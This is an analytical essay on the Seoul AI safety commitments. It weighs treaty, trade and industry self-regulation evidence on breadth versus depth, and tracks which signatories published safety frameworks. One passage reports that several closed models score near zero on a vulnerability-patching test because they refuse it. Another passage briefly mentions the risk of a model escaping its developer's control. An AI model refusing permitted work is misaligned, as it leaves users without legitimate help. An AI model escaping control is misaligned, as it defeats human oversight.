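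The assumption of a purely public benefit is also doubtful. Security that stops a thief from copying a model's weights protects the company's own investment, and careful testing may prevent an accident that would hurt the company first. Companies would do some of this without a pledge, so that part would not count as depth. The costs also differ from those in the climate model. A developer that delays a release loses more if its rivals do not delay theirs, whereas in Harstad's basic model the cost of a contribution does not depend on what others contribute. Barrett allows for the cost of cooperating to fall as more parties cooperate, and still finds a limit on how many parties can sustain full cooperation. Such costs also make restraint fragile, since one company's departure raises the cost for those that stay.

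The companies also differ in size, in how close they are to the frontier, and in which governments can put pressure on them. Barrett warns against applying a theory about countries to firms, because firms can often make contracts that courts enforce, and they cannot negotiate openly where the law forbids them to cooperate. These objections apply less to the Seoul commitments, which are not an enforceable contract and which the companies made publicly at the invitation of two governments. Still, a government can turn a voluntary practice into law for the companies it regulates, and countries have no such authority over them.

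Another problem with w, which Spycher and Winkler (2020) point out in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, is that Finus and Maus assume members contribute the reduced amount, although no individual member has an interest in doing so. Spycher and Winkler describe an emissions permit market with refunds that would give members the right incentive, but the Seoul commitments have no comparable mechanism.

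Spycher and Winkler also find that, even within this family of models, the trade-off can disappear when someone in each country appoints an agent to make its decisions. If the agent decides only on emissions, the people appointed care more about the environment than those who appoint them, so any attempt at a modest agreement fails and the result is a narrow, deep one. If the agent also decides whether to join, an agreement can be both broad and deep.

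### What each explanation predicts

If the companies joined because the commitments demanded little, their frameworks should be close to what each was already doing or would soon have done, and the companies that started with the least should have the weakest frameworks. Nearly all of them should keep the pledge, because it is easy to keep. Missing frameworks would count against the simplest version of this explanation. A more demanding pledge should also attract fewer companies. The White House pledge of September 2026 fits that pattern, since it includes independent audits and has six participants, but it is only one case, and different governments were involved.

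If the companies signed mainly for their reputations, they would have received most of the benefit at the announcement and faced most of the burden afterwards. They would be keen to sign when governments and journalists are watching, and would do least where nobody checks. The exact wording should have little effect on who signs. If staying out becomes more embarrassing as the list grows, companies that hesitated should join later, probably around another summit. Reputation could also produce some depth, but only if customers, investors or officials read the frameworks and can tell a specific one from a vague one.

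The third possibility is that letting companies set their own levels avoids the trade-off. If so, the leading companies' frameworks should stay at least as demanding after others join, and the companies that started with nothing should move some way towards them. Large differences between frameworks would not be evidence of failure. It would be a bad sign if the leaders lowered their standards to match weaker ones, because the companies would then be converging on a common level that the text never required. This could happen, for example, through competitor-relative clauses, which let a company judge or relax its safeguards based on what its rivals do.

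The list of signatories does not show whether companies signed because the commitments demanded little or because signing helped their reputation, since a company will sign for a small gain if the burden is small enough. Their later conduct is more informative. A company that signed because the commitments demanded little should have published an undemanding framework on time, while one that wanted only the announcement may have published nothing.

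## How the trade-off has fared in tests on other agreements

Researchers have tested the trade-off between breadth and depth on environmental treaties, trade agreements and industry codes of conduct, and in experiments where students played games for small sums of money. The results support a narrower claim than the theory makes. Numerical targets seem to deter parties from joining, but there is little sign that monitoring does, at least in the weak forms that many agreements contain. One experiment also found that asking for less did not attract more participants.

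### Treaties

The broadest test, *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013), covers 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. The researchers read each text and recorded whether it had features such as a numerical target or a procedure for settling disputes. They then counted how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, a number that ranged from 1 to 180. Their statistical model estimates how ratifications varied with each feature, after accounting for the treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open. All of the treaties were open to every country, so a low count doesn't mean that few countries were invited.

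| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Bernauer and colleagues found that only numerical targets reduced participation, though they had expected monitoring and enforcement to reduce it too. They suggest that a numerical target shows a government exactly how far its policies are from what the treaty requires, leaves it less room to adapt to surprises, and makes failure more embarrassing.

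The result for monitoring and enforcement is less reassuring than it looks. The margins of error are wide enough that either feature could reduce ratifications by about a fifth or raise them by about two fifths. Bernauer and colleagues also recorded only whether a provision existed, and they acknowledge that many may be nominal, which would give governments no reason to avoid a treaty.

Negotiators also choose the text with ratification in mind. If they expect a strict clause to drive countries away, they may remove it before the treaty opens, so it never appears in the data. Bernauer and colleagues say their estimates therefore probably understate how much specific obligations, and perhaps monitoring and enforcement, deter countries. The estimate of how much assistance attracts countries is probably too high, because negotiators who need poor countries to join are more likely to offer them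 money.

Recording one answer for a whole treaty also hides differences in what each country has to do. The Kyoto Protocol counts as a treaty with targets, and 109 countries in the data had ratified it, but most of them had no binding target. The ozone treaty is a better example of combining targets with broad membership. It had 164 ratifications despite specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement, and a fund paid for by industrial countries helped poorer ones comply.

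These figures concern the depth written into agreements. For trade agreements, researchers can come closer to measuring the depth achieved in practice, because economists have a standard method for estimating how much two countries would trade without an agreement. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) applies this method to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. The paper's main dataset has 681,086 observations, each recording one country's imports from another in a single year between 1948 and 2012.

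In 1948, when the GATT had ten members, two countries that both belonged traded about 20 per cent more than the model would otherwise predict. The effect shrank as others joined, and by about 1964, with some 60 members, it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO's written rules were stricter, but its effect also shrank as membership grew. The effect was largest in 1995, when the WTO had 98 members, and had faded by 2005, when it had about 148.

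Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Any member could block new rules, so governments that had given up tariffs could switch to forms of protection that the rules did not cover. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The Seoul signatories cannot veto each other's frameworks, so this explanation does not apply to them.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not robust. When Bearce and colleagues use a stricter statistical method, they find that the GATT has no positive effect on trade at any size, so there is no benefit that could shrink as membership grew. The WTO result still holds. Membership also grew in nearly every period, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from anything else that made membership less valuable over time. Later entrants may have gained less from joining, which would lower the average even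 if the founders cooperated as much as ever.

### Industry programmes

A closer precedent for the Seoul commitments is Responsible Care, which the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public was blaming the whole industry. The association required all its members to accept ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices.

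The codes listed what companies had to work on but not what they had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could in principle have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short when King and Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

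King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data cover 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms, and they polluted more than comparable non-members.

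King and Lenox attribute this partly to opportunism, in which poor performers join a programme to look like good ones. That may be right, but many of the 130 members in 1990 probably already belonged to the association and had to accept the programme to keep their membership. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They too polluted more than comparable non-members, but so did the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty firms rushed to join. The pledge, which carried no sanctions, clearly failed to keep poor performers out, but it is less certain that it attracted them.

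King and Lenox found no sign that joining the programme made a firm reduce its pollution faster. Members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990, although this difference is not statistically significant once the model allows for fixed differences between firms. In a separate comparison with the years before the programme, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. That gap remains significant after the same adjustment. King and Lenox warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The models also explain little of the variation between firms. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so an observer with no comparison group could easily have credited the programme.

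Companies may have benefited anyway. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This is consistent with the idea that a pledge can protect an industry's reputation without changing its members' behaviour much.

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, seems to have worked better. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They estimate that certified facilities spent less time in breach of government rules than they would have without joining. Their analysis accounts for each facility's past record and the possibility that better-run facilities are more likely to seek certification. In a companion paper, *Covenants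 with weak swords*, they report that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

ISO 14001's written requirements are hardly more demanding about results than Responsible Care's were. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that a firm needs a system for working towards legal compliance but does not have to achieve it. The obvious difference is outside auditing. Firms may declare their own compliance with ISO 14001, but ISO strongly encourages them to have an independent auditor certify it, and Potoski and Prakash studied certified facilities.

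Potoski and Prakash conjecture that audits deter deliberate violations, but they have no direct evidence. They also think that the required management system helps firms discover rules they were breaking out of ignorance. Cost could matter too, since setting up a system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, which would discourage a firm that only wanted the label. None of these studies compared two programmes that were identical except for the audits.

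ISO 14001, the audited programme, was also much narrower, at least in the United States. By 2001, 1,645 American facilities had registered, while the country had more than 122,000 large regulated facilities. Responsible Care's members made up only about a tenth of chemical firms but owned roughly a third of the industry's facilities and accounted for most of its output. This difference in breadth fits the trade-off, although ISO 14001 was only five years old and growing by about 50 per cent a year worldwide.

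Potoski and Prakash also argue that membership of a club stops distinguishing a firm once everybody belongs. As the Seoul list grew, a company would therefore gain less credit for signing, even if staying out became more embarrassing, and would have to do more to stand out.

Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that gave his research with Lenox some credit for the reform. A weak pledge can therefore be a step towards a stronger one, though in this case it took more than a decade and published evidence that the first version was not working.

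### Laboratory games

Firms and countries choose which agreements to join, so those that join a demanding one may differ from those that join a weak one in ways that no dataset records. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different rules. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010), 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. In each of ten rounds, players contributed between 0 and 100 points each to a common project. A player who contributed x points lost x² points, and every point that anyone contributed gave each of the ten players 10 points. A selfish player would contribute 5 points, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 50.

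Some groups played without a coalition. In others, players first decided simultaneously whether to join one. Outsiders could contribute whatever they liked, but members had to follow a rule that differed between groups.

| Rule | Members predicted | Members on average | Average contribution, all players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | – | 12.3 |
| Members contribute what is best for them jointly | 3 | 3.5 | 12.1 |
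| Members contribute half of that | 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose minimums and the lowest binds them all | 3, though other sizes are possible | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| The same, but all ten must take part | 10 | 10 | 22.1 |

The demanding coalition stayed about as small as the theory predicts. Halving the requirement should have doubled the membership, but it attracted no additional members, and contributions fell. This is direct evidence against Finus and Maus's argument that modest agreements draw in more parties. Under the game's payoffs, an outsider would have gained 50 points by joining a modest coalition of three. Players may have passed up this gain because they could not see the coalition's size when they chose, or because 50 points were worth only half a euro.

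More players joined when members could set the terms. They decided whether to join before anyone proposed a minimum, so they did not yet know what joining would require. The trade-off reappeared within the coalition, where each additional member lowered the binding minimum by about 7 percentage points relative to what would have been best for the members jointly. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a relatively strict minimum. About 65 per cent of contributions under this rule were exactly at the minimum.

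The best results came from groups in which nobody could stay out. Their contributions averaged 27.5 over the last five rounds, twice the average for voluntary coalitions with the same rule. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude in the published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), that the experiment confirms the theory's pessimism. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) tested different majority requirements for setting members' contributions. This changed the coalitions' depth and breadth but made no significant difference to the players' overall welfare.

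Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a procedure closer to Seoul's. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. Every chip contributed gave each player a small return. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Players set a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups, players also graded each other, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end.

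Grading raised pledges and, in two of the three versions, significantly raised targets, but it had much less effect on contributions. The largest increase in contributions was 19 per cent, in groups that expected grades at the end, and it fell just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.112). That increase would still have been useful, since it reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. People who pledged little nearly always gave little, but large pledges were only sometimes followed by large contributions.

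When the players graded each other before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades to those who had pledged more. Once they could see contributions, they graded mainly on those, and at the end they marked down players with high pledges, who had often failed to keep them. Reviewers of a newly published safety framework are like the players who graded before anyone had contributed. They can compare what companies promise, and a company can do well in that comparison before it has kept any of its promises.

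Experiments also raise doubts about letting each party choose its own level. In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) simulated climate talks with members of Model United Nations associations, who practise diplomacy as a hobby. Their results support the idea that negotiating one common commitment leads to more ambitious action than negotiating individual ones, whereas Gilligan's bargaining model was more favourable to individual commitments.

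Students' choices are a rough guide to how firms would behave. The Magdeburg players earned about €11 each, had identical payoffs and knew exactly what a contribution was worth, whereas AI developers differ greatly and disagree about how large the risks are. The players were also anonymous. A company's customers, employees and regulators know its name, so a bad review could affect it more than a bad grade affected a student. But the students who played without a coalition began by contributing about three times the selfish amount, and a firm answerable to investors might be less generous. The experiments are more useful for showing which rules help, and why, than for predicting how much any company will do.

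### What Seoul asked for and left out

Given these studies, the long list of signatories is unsurprising. Of all the features studied, numerical targets have the clearest link to low participation, and the Seoul text had none. A company could therefore sign without knowing how far its practices were from what it would later have to promise, much as the Magdeburg students joined a coalition before its terms existed.

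The Seoul commitments also had no secretariat of their own. Bernauer and colleagues found that treaties with a secretariat attracted fewer countries, but this result is no longer statistically significant when they leave out protocols. They suspect that a secretariat is mainly a sign of an ambitious treaty.

The lack of monitoring and enforcement is harder to justify as a way to attract more signatories. The treaty data show no clear sign that such provisions reduce membership, and the comparison between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 suggests that outside checks may make a pledge more effective. The governments might have been able to require some independent checking and still keep most of the signatories. But companies would probably worry more about a real audit than governments do about a nominal provision, and the low American take-up of ISO 14001 is a reason for caution.

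The Seoul commitments also lacked the features associated with higher participation in treaties. They offered no assistance to companies writing their first framework and no procedure for settling disagreements about what the text required. Such help might have attracted smaller developers without weakening the obligations, although financial assistance probably matters less to Samsung than to a poor country.

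The pledge most resembles the early Responsible Care, because both let companies set their own goals without outside verification. That precedent suggests the pledge will attract many members but change their behaviour little. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care's effect because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. No comparable record of safety work existed for AI developers when their frameworks fell due in February 2025, so the first thing outsiders could check was whether each company had published its framework.

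## Who signed, who stayed out and who published

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. They were ten of the sixteen companies that signed at the summit and two of the four that joined in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, lists nothing for six of the others. Of the remaining two, IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither among the published frameworks.

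| Signatory | Home country | Signed | First framework | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | September 2023 | Version 3.4 (2026) |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | December 2023 | Published, since revised |
| Google | United States | May 2024 | May 2024 | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Magic | United States | February 2025 | July 2024 | Published |
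| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Mid-2024 | Published |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published, since revised |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published |
| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | February 2025 | Published |
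| xAI | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | Published, since revised |
| Nvidia | United States | February 2025 | Early 2025 | Published |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | None | Summary of existing practices only |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | May 2024 | None | Framework for on-device AI only |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None | Nothing by June 2026 |
| Zhipu | China | May 2024 | None | Nothing by June 2026 |
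| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None | Nothing by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None | Nothing by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None | Nothing by December 2025 |
| 01.ai | China | February 2025 | None | Nothing by December 2025 |

The 2026 entries for Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) come from the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute graded nine leading developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Companies that already had frameworks kept revising them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and METR lists five new versions of Anthropic's policy since February.

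Mistral is the most surprising absence, because it has continued to sign similar documents. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (METR, 2025). Mistral may therefore have an unpublished framework, but that would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, which call for a public one. In November 2026 it also signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that six weeks earlier Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called the American debate over AI safety a cover for rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down.

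Mistral does some of what a framework would describe. When it previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026, it planned to hold back the weights until the end of the month while cybersecurity specialists and state authorities red-teamed the model. But Mistral has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have made it keep the weights private. This matters in practice because Mistral reports that the model ranks among the top five in the world on an independent index of cybersecurity ability and has the highest score of any model on a test of reproducing and patching real software flaws. Several leading closed models score near zero on that test because they refuse to do it.

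### How much of the frontier the pledge covers

Seven of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded have signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven have published a framework. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed. Neither did Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up behind the Kimi models, or ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei. Their absence attracted less notice in May 2024, when DeepSeek was little known outside China.

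Coverage in late 2026 is much better for the best-known closed models than for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make those closed models, have all had frameworks since before the summit. Mistral compared its open-weight Large 4 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and none of these five companies appears on METR's list of published frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never signed, while Zhipu and Mistral signed but published no framework.

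This gap matters because open-weight models are not far behind. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives Zhipu's own figures for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 84.5 per cent, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zhipu's in-house coding test, it scored 34.5 per cent, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 39.5. The same report attributes price cuts by American developers in August 2026 to competition from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. Such competition makes restraint harder for the companies that did sign, since customers who think a signatory's model arrives too late or refuses too readily can switch to another developer's.

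The pledge covers nearly everything that matters if the main danger comes from whichever model is most capable at the time. It covers much less if the danger comes from any model above a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a weapon, and coverage gets worse as more developers reach that level. The second view seems to fit misuse better, though this is less clear for risks such as a model escaping its developer's control.

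Some developers that stayed out of the pledge have still worked on safety. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed non-signatory, published a risk mitigation strategy and results from its own evaluations in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Those publications are closer to what the commitments called for than anything from the three Chinese signatories. In autumn 2026, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* mentioned a new safety department at ByteDance and Kimi's curbs on offensive cyber use.

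### What the deadline changed

The first frameworks did not arrive at a steady rate.

| Period | Length in months | First frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to May 2024 | 9 | 3 |
| June 2024 to January 2025 | 8 | 2 |
| February and March 2025 | 2 | 7 |
| April to December 2025 | 9 | 0 |

The count agrees with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which noted in an update that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. Nearly all of the increase came within weeks of the Paris summit. The deadline was probably part of the reason Meta, Cohere and G42, an Emirati technology group, finished their policies in the same month. xAI's first version was still a draft, which also suggests that the company was working to a deadline.

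The bunching is good evidence that the pledge affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have published nothing. A company with a finished policy might have held it until a week when ministers and journalists were paying attention. Companies could also see regulation coming. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute links a later round of policy updates with legal deadlines in the US and Europe. Those deadlines do not explain why companies published in February 2025, but they could explain why a company thought a policy was worth writing.

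Downs and colleagues suggested two rough baselines for treaties, and these give very different estimates of the pledge's effect on safety frameworks. The first is the situation on the day of signing. Three companies had frameworks then and nine more followed, so the pledge could have produced up to nine. But Magic published its framework seven months before it signed, so the pledge could have produced at most eight.

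The second baseline extends the trend from the nine months to May 2024, when three frameworks came out, or one every three months. At that rate there would have been about six by the end of March 2025. There were twelve, so the pledge seems to have doubled the number. By December 2025 the trend would have reached about nine, but the actual count was still twelve. On this baseline, the pledge's apparent effect halved within nine months, and the pledge mostly brought forward frameworks that would have come out later anyway.

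The trend probably overstates how willing companies were to publish without the summit. It rests on three cases, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the developers most likely to write such a policy unprompted. Google DeepMind published its policy only days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may have hastened that one too. Excluding it, the earlier rate was two policies in nine months. The table's empty final row is further evidence. If the practice had been spreading by itself, one or two of the remaining signatories, or a company that never signed, should have published later in 2025. None did, although most of the companies at all inclined to publish had already done so by then.

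My reading of these figures would be worth more with a comparison group, and the obvious one is poor.

Every company on METR's list of published frameworks is a signatory, but this is weak evidence that signing had a large effect, because a company willing to write a framework is also more willing to promise one. Zhipu, Mistral and other signatories did not publish frameworks, so signing alone was not enough to make a company publish.

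Companies with other reasons to publish did so more often. The three groupings below overlap, and the numbers are small.

| Group of signatories | Published | Rest of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Headquartered in the United States | 9 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Had signed the 2023 White House commitments | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Founding or early members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |

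The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on the earlier American pledge and found the same division. The six forum members all scored at least 66 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. Membership may have made the work easier, since the forum has published technical reports on how to write and apply frameworks, but the forum may also simply attract companies that take the subject seriously. Wealth doesn't fully explain the difference, since IBM and Samsung are rich and published no framework for severe risks, while Magic, a start-up, published one.

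Signatories from China and the Middle East were the least likely to publish. The UK government had presented their inclusion as a world first, a sign of the pledge's breadth, but only one of the five, G42, published.

A company may publish a framework and still change little internally. As of June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answers to a survey.

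### Why most Chinese developers stayed out

Nearly every Chinese developer was absent in May 2024, which needs explaining if low demands were enough to bring companies in. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, having realised how much their support would matter. Only Zhipu signed, but Singer adds that the others' absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest.

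On 24 December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a similar set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, a body that works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The seventeen included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, as well as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. Singer finds some of the wording identical to Seoul's and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese commitments.

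The largest difference in substance is that the Seoul commitments are built around thresholds, or "redlines", and the Chinese ones are not. Singer suggests that redlines could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Singer offers this to explain the difference between the two texts, but it could also explain why companies declined to sign in Seoul. If so, the depth of the written commitments kept some of them out.

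The Chinese pledge was also more demanding because CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for evaluations. No one had a comparable role under the Seoul commitments. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT also tested fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu itself in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk, though it anonymised most of its results.

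Chinese companies declined a pledge that called for thresholds but had no follow-up, and signed one that included follow-up without thresholds. Bernauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in environmental treaties, where numerical targets reduced participation and monitoring had no clear effect. The difference in terms may explain the companies' choices, but the two pledges also had different sponsors. Singer observes that Chinese industry has closer ties to government than Western industry does, and that ideas gain legitimacy in China from having domestic roots. A company might therefore sign a pledge proposed by its own ministry's think tank and decline a similar one from the British and South Korean governments, regardless of the specific terms.

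MiniMax and 01.ai, the two late Chinese signatories, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, six weeks after endorsing the domestic pledge. The Seoul text still called for thresholds, so a change in its demands cannot have persuaded them. The politics had changed, however. China's government had declined to sign the declaration that governments issued at Seoul (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), but it sent a vice premier to the Paris summit and signed the final statement. This timing suggests that the sponsor explains these two companies' decisions better than the text does.

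It does not explain why the other fourteen companies that endorsed the Chinese pledge did not join the Seoul commitments. Some may have objected to thresholds after all, and others may have seen little to gain from a second pledge once they had a domestic one. DeepSeek was also absent when Chinese companies renewed the domestic commitments in 2025, even though the renewal added only a little on frontier risks and international cooperation. Its absence from Seoul may therefore have had little to do with redlines in particular.

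Thresholds have since become easier to discuss in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping the option to shut systems down. Its listed contributors include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax. The report does not represent their employers' views, and their contributions do not show that the companies will adopt its recommendations.

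### Whether low demands explain who joined

The simplest version of the theory predicted that nearly all signatories would keep an undemanding pledge. But eight of the twenty missed its only deadline, which was to publish a framework by the Paris summit. Some signatories therefore thought that writing a framework was more trouble than it was worth. They signed anyway, probably because they expected no penalty for not writing one. MiniMax and 01.ai signed three days before the summit opened, by which time a company that meant to meet the deadline would have needed a nearly finished framework.

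The wording hardly matters to a company prepared to sign and do nothing. A stricter text would have been no more of a burden to Mistral or 01.ai than this one was, as long as nobody enforced it. In the version of Harstad's model that includes a private gain from signing, such a company joins whenever that gain is above zero. The gain might be goodwill from governments or a place on an official list of leading developers. For a Chinese company without clear backing from Beijing, the gain could have been negative.

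A company that intended to keep its word would have weighed everything the commitments required, so the text may have deterred the more conscientious companies. DeepSeek or Alibaba could have stayed out because they took the promise to stop development more seriously than some signatories did. There is no direct evidence of this, and neither company had published a framework by June 2026. Still, the possibility makes a signature a poor guide to which of two companies is more careful.

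Low demands better explain why the American companies signed. Signing required little new from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each had to write a new framework, which was modest work for companies of their size, and they did it. It is unknown whether they would have accepted fixed thresholds or an outside inspector, because the governments did not make either a condition of signing.

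The Paris declaration of November 2026 is a partial test of the trade-off between breadth and depth. Like the Seoul commitments, it sets no shared risk limits, but developers commit to building shutdown mechanisms and, where appropriate, to supporting independent evaluation of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Two companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments therefore stayed out of the somewhat firmer text, while one Seoul signatory that had not published a framework signed it.

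## Zhipu and xAI as test cases

Zhipu and xAI both signed in May 2024 without a published framework. By the deadline, xAI had a draft and Zhipu had nothing. Companies seldom explain why they sign a pledge, so any account of their motives has to rely on what they stood to gain, what they did afterwards and what consequences they faced for falling short.

### Zhipu before and after signing

Zhipu was a start-up backed by much larger firms. The Hindu reported at the time of the summit that these included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi. Alibaba and Tencent also build large models but did not sign the commitments, so they had a stake in a signatory without taking on its obligations.

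As the only Chinese signatory, Zhipu received unusual attention. China Daily named Zhipu and described the rest as "15 companies from the US, the Middle East and Europe". The Hindu also put Zhipu first, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* listed it in the same report as "some of the biggest US tech giants". IBM signed the same text but got only a passing mention. Zhipu could therefore plausibly have signed for reputational reasons, although the coverage doesn't prove that it did.

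Zhipu later gave inconsistent accounts of its framework. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about the status of the frameworks they had promised at Seoul, and Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress". But METR had listed twelve published frameworks that March, none of them Zhipu's. In the institute's survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), Zhipu said it had not yet published an official framework.

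The 2025 answer was almost certainly wrong, but it may have been a misunderstanding. None of the options described a company that had written a framework without publishing it, and such a company might have picked "in progress" as the closest match. Zhipu may also have been thinking of the Chinese industry commitments it had endorsed in December 2024. Still, the first option, that no official framework had been published, was accurate.

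In both years, Zhipu also reported a written policy of telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the level of risk at which its own framework would bar deployment. A company without a framework would have no such level, so either Zhipu has a framework it has not published or it answered the question loosely. In 2025, xAI and OpenAI both answered that they had no such policy.

| Subject | Zhipu's answer in 2025 | Zhipu's answer in 2026 |
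|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, implementation in progress | None published yet |
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | More than ten, working on immediate product safety |
| Training a model for dangerous tasks to test its limits | Three or more areas, including biology, chemistry and cyberattacks | At most two areas; it named only deceptive alignment and autonomy |
| Emergency response | Rapid rollback, rapid restriction, a written plan and government contacts | The same, plus a live drill |
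| Plan for keeping artificial general intelligence safe | Exists but is internal | Exists but is internal |

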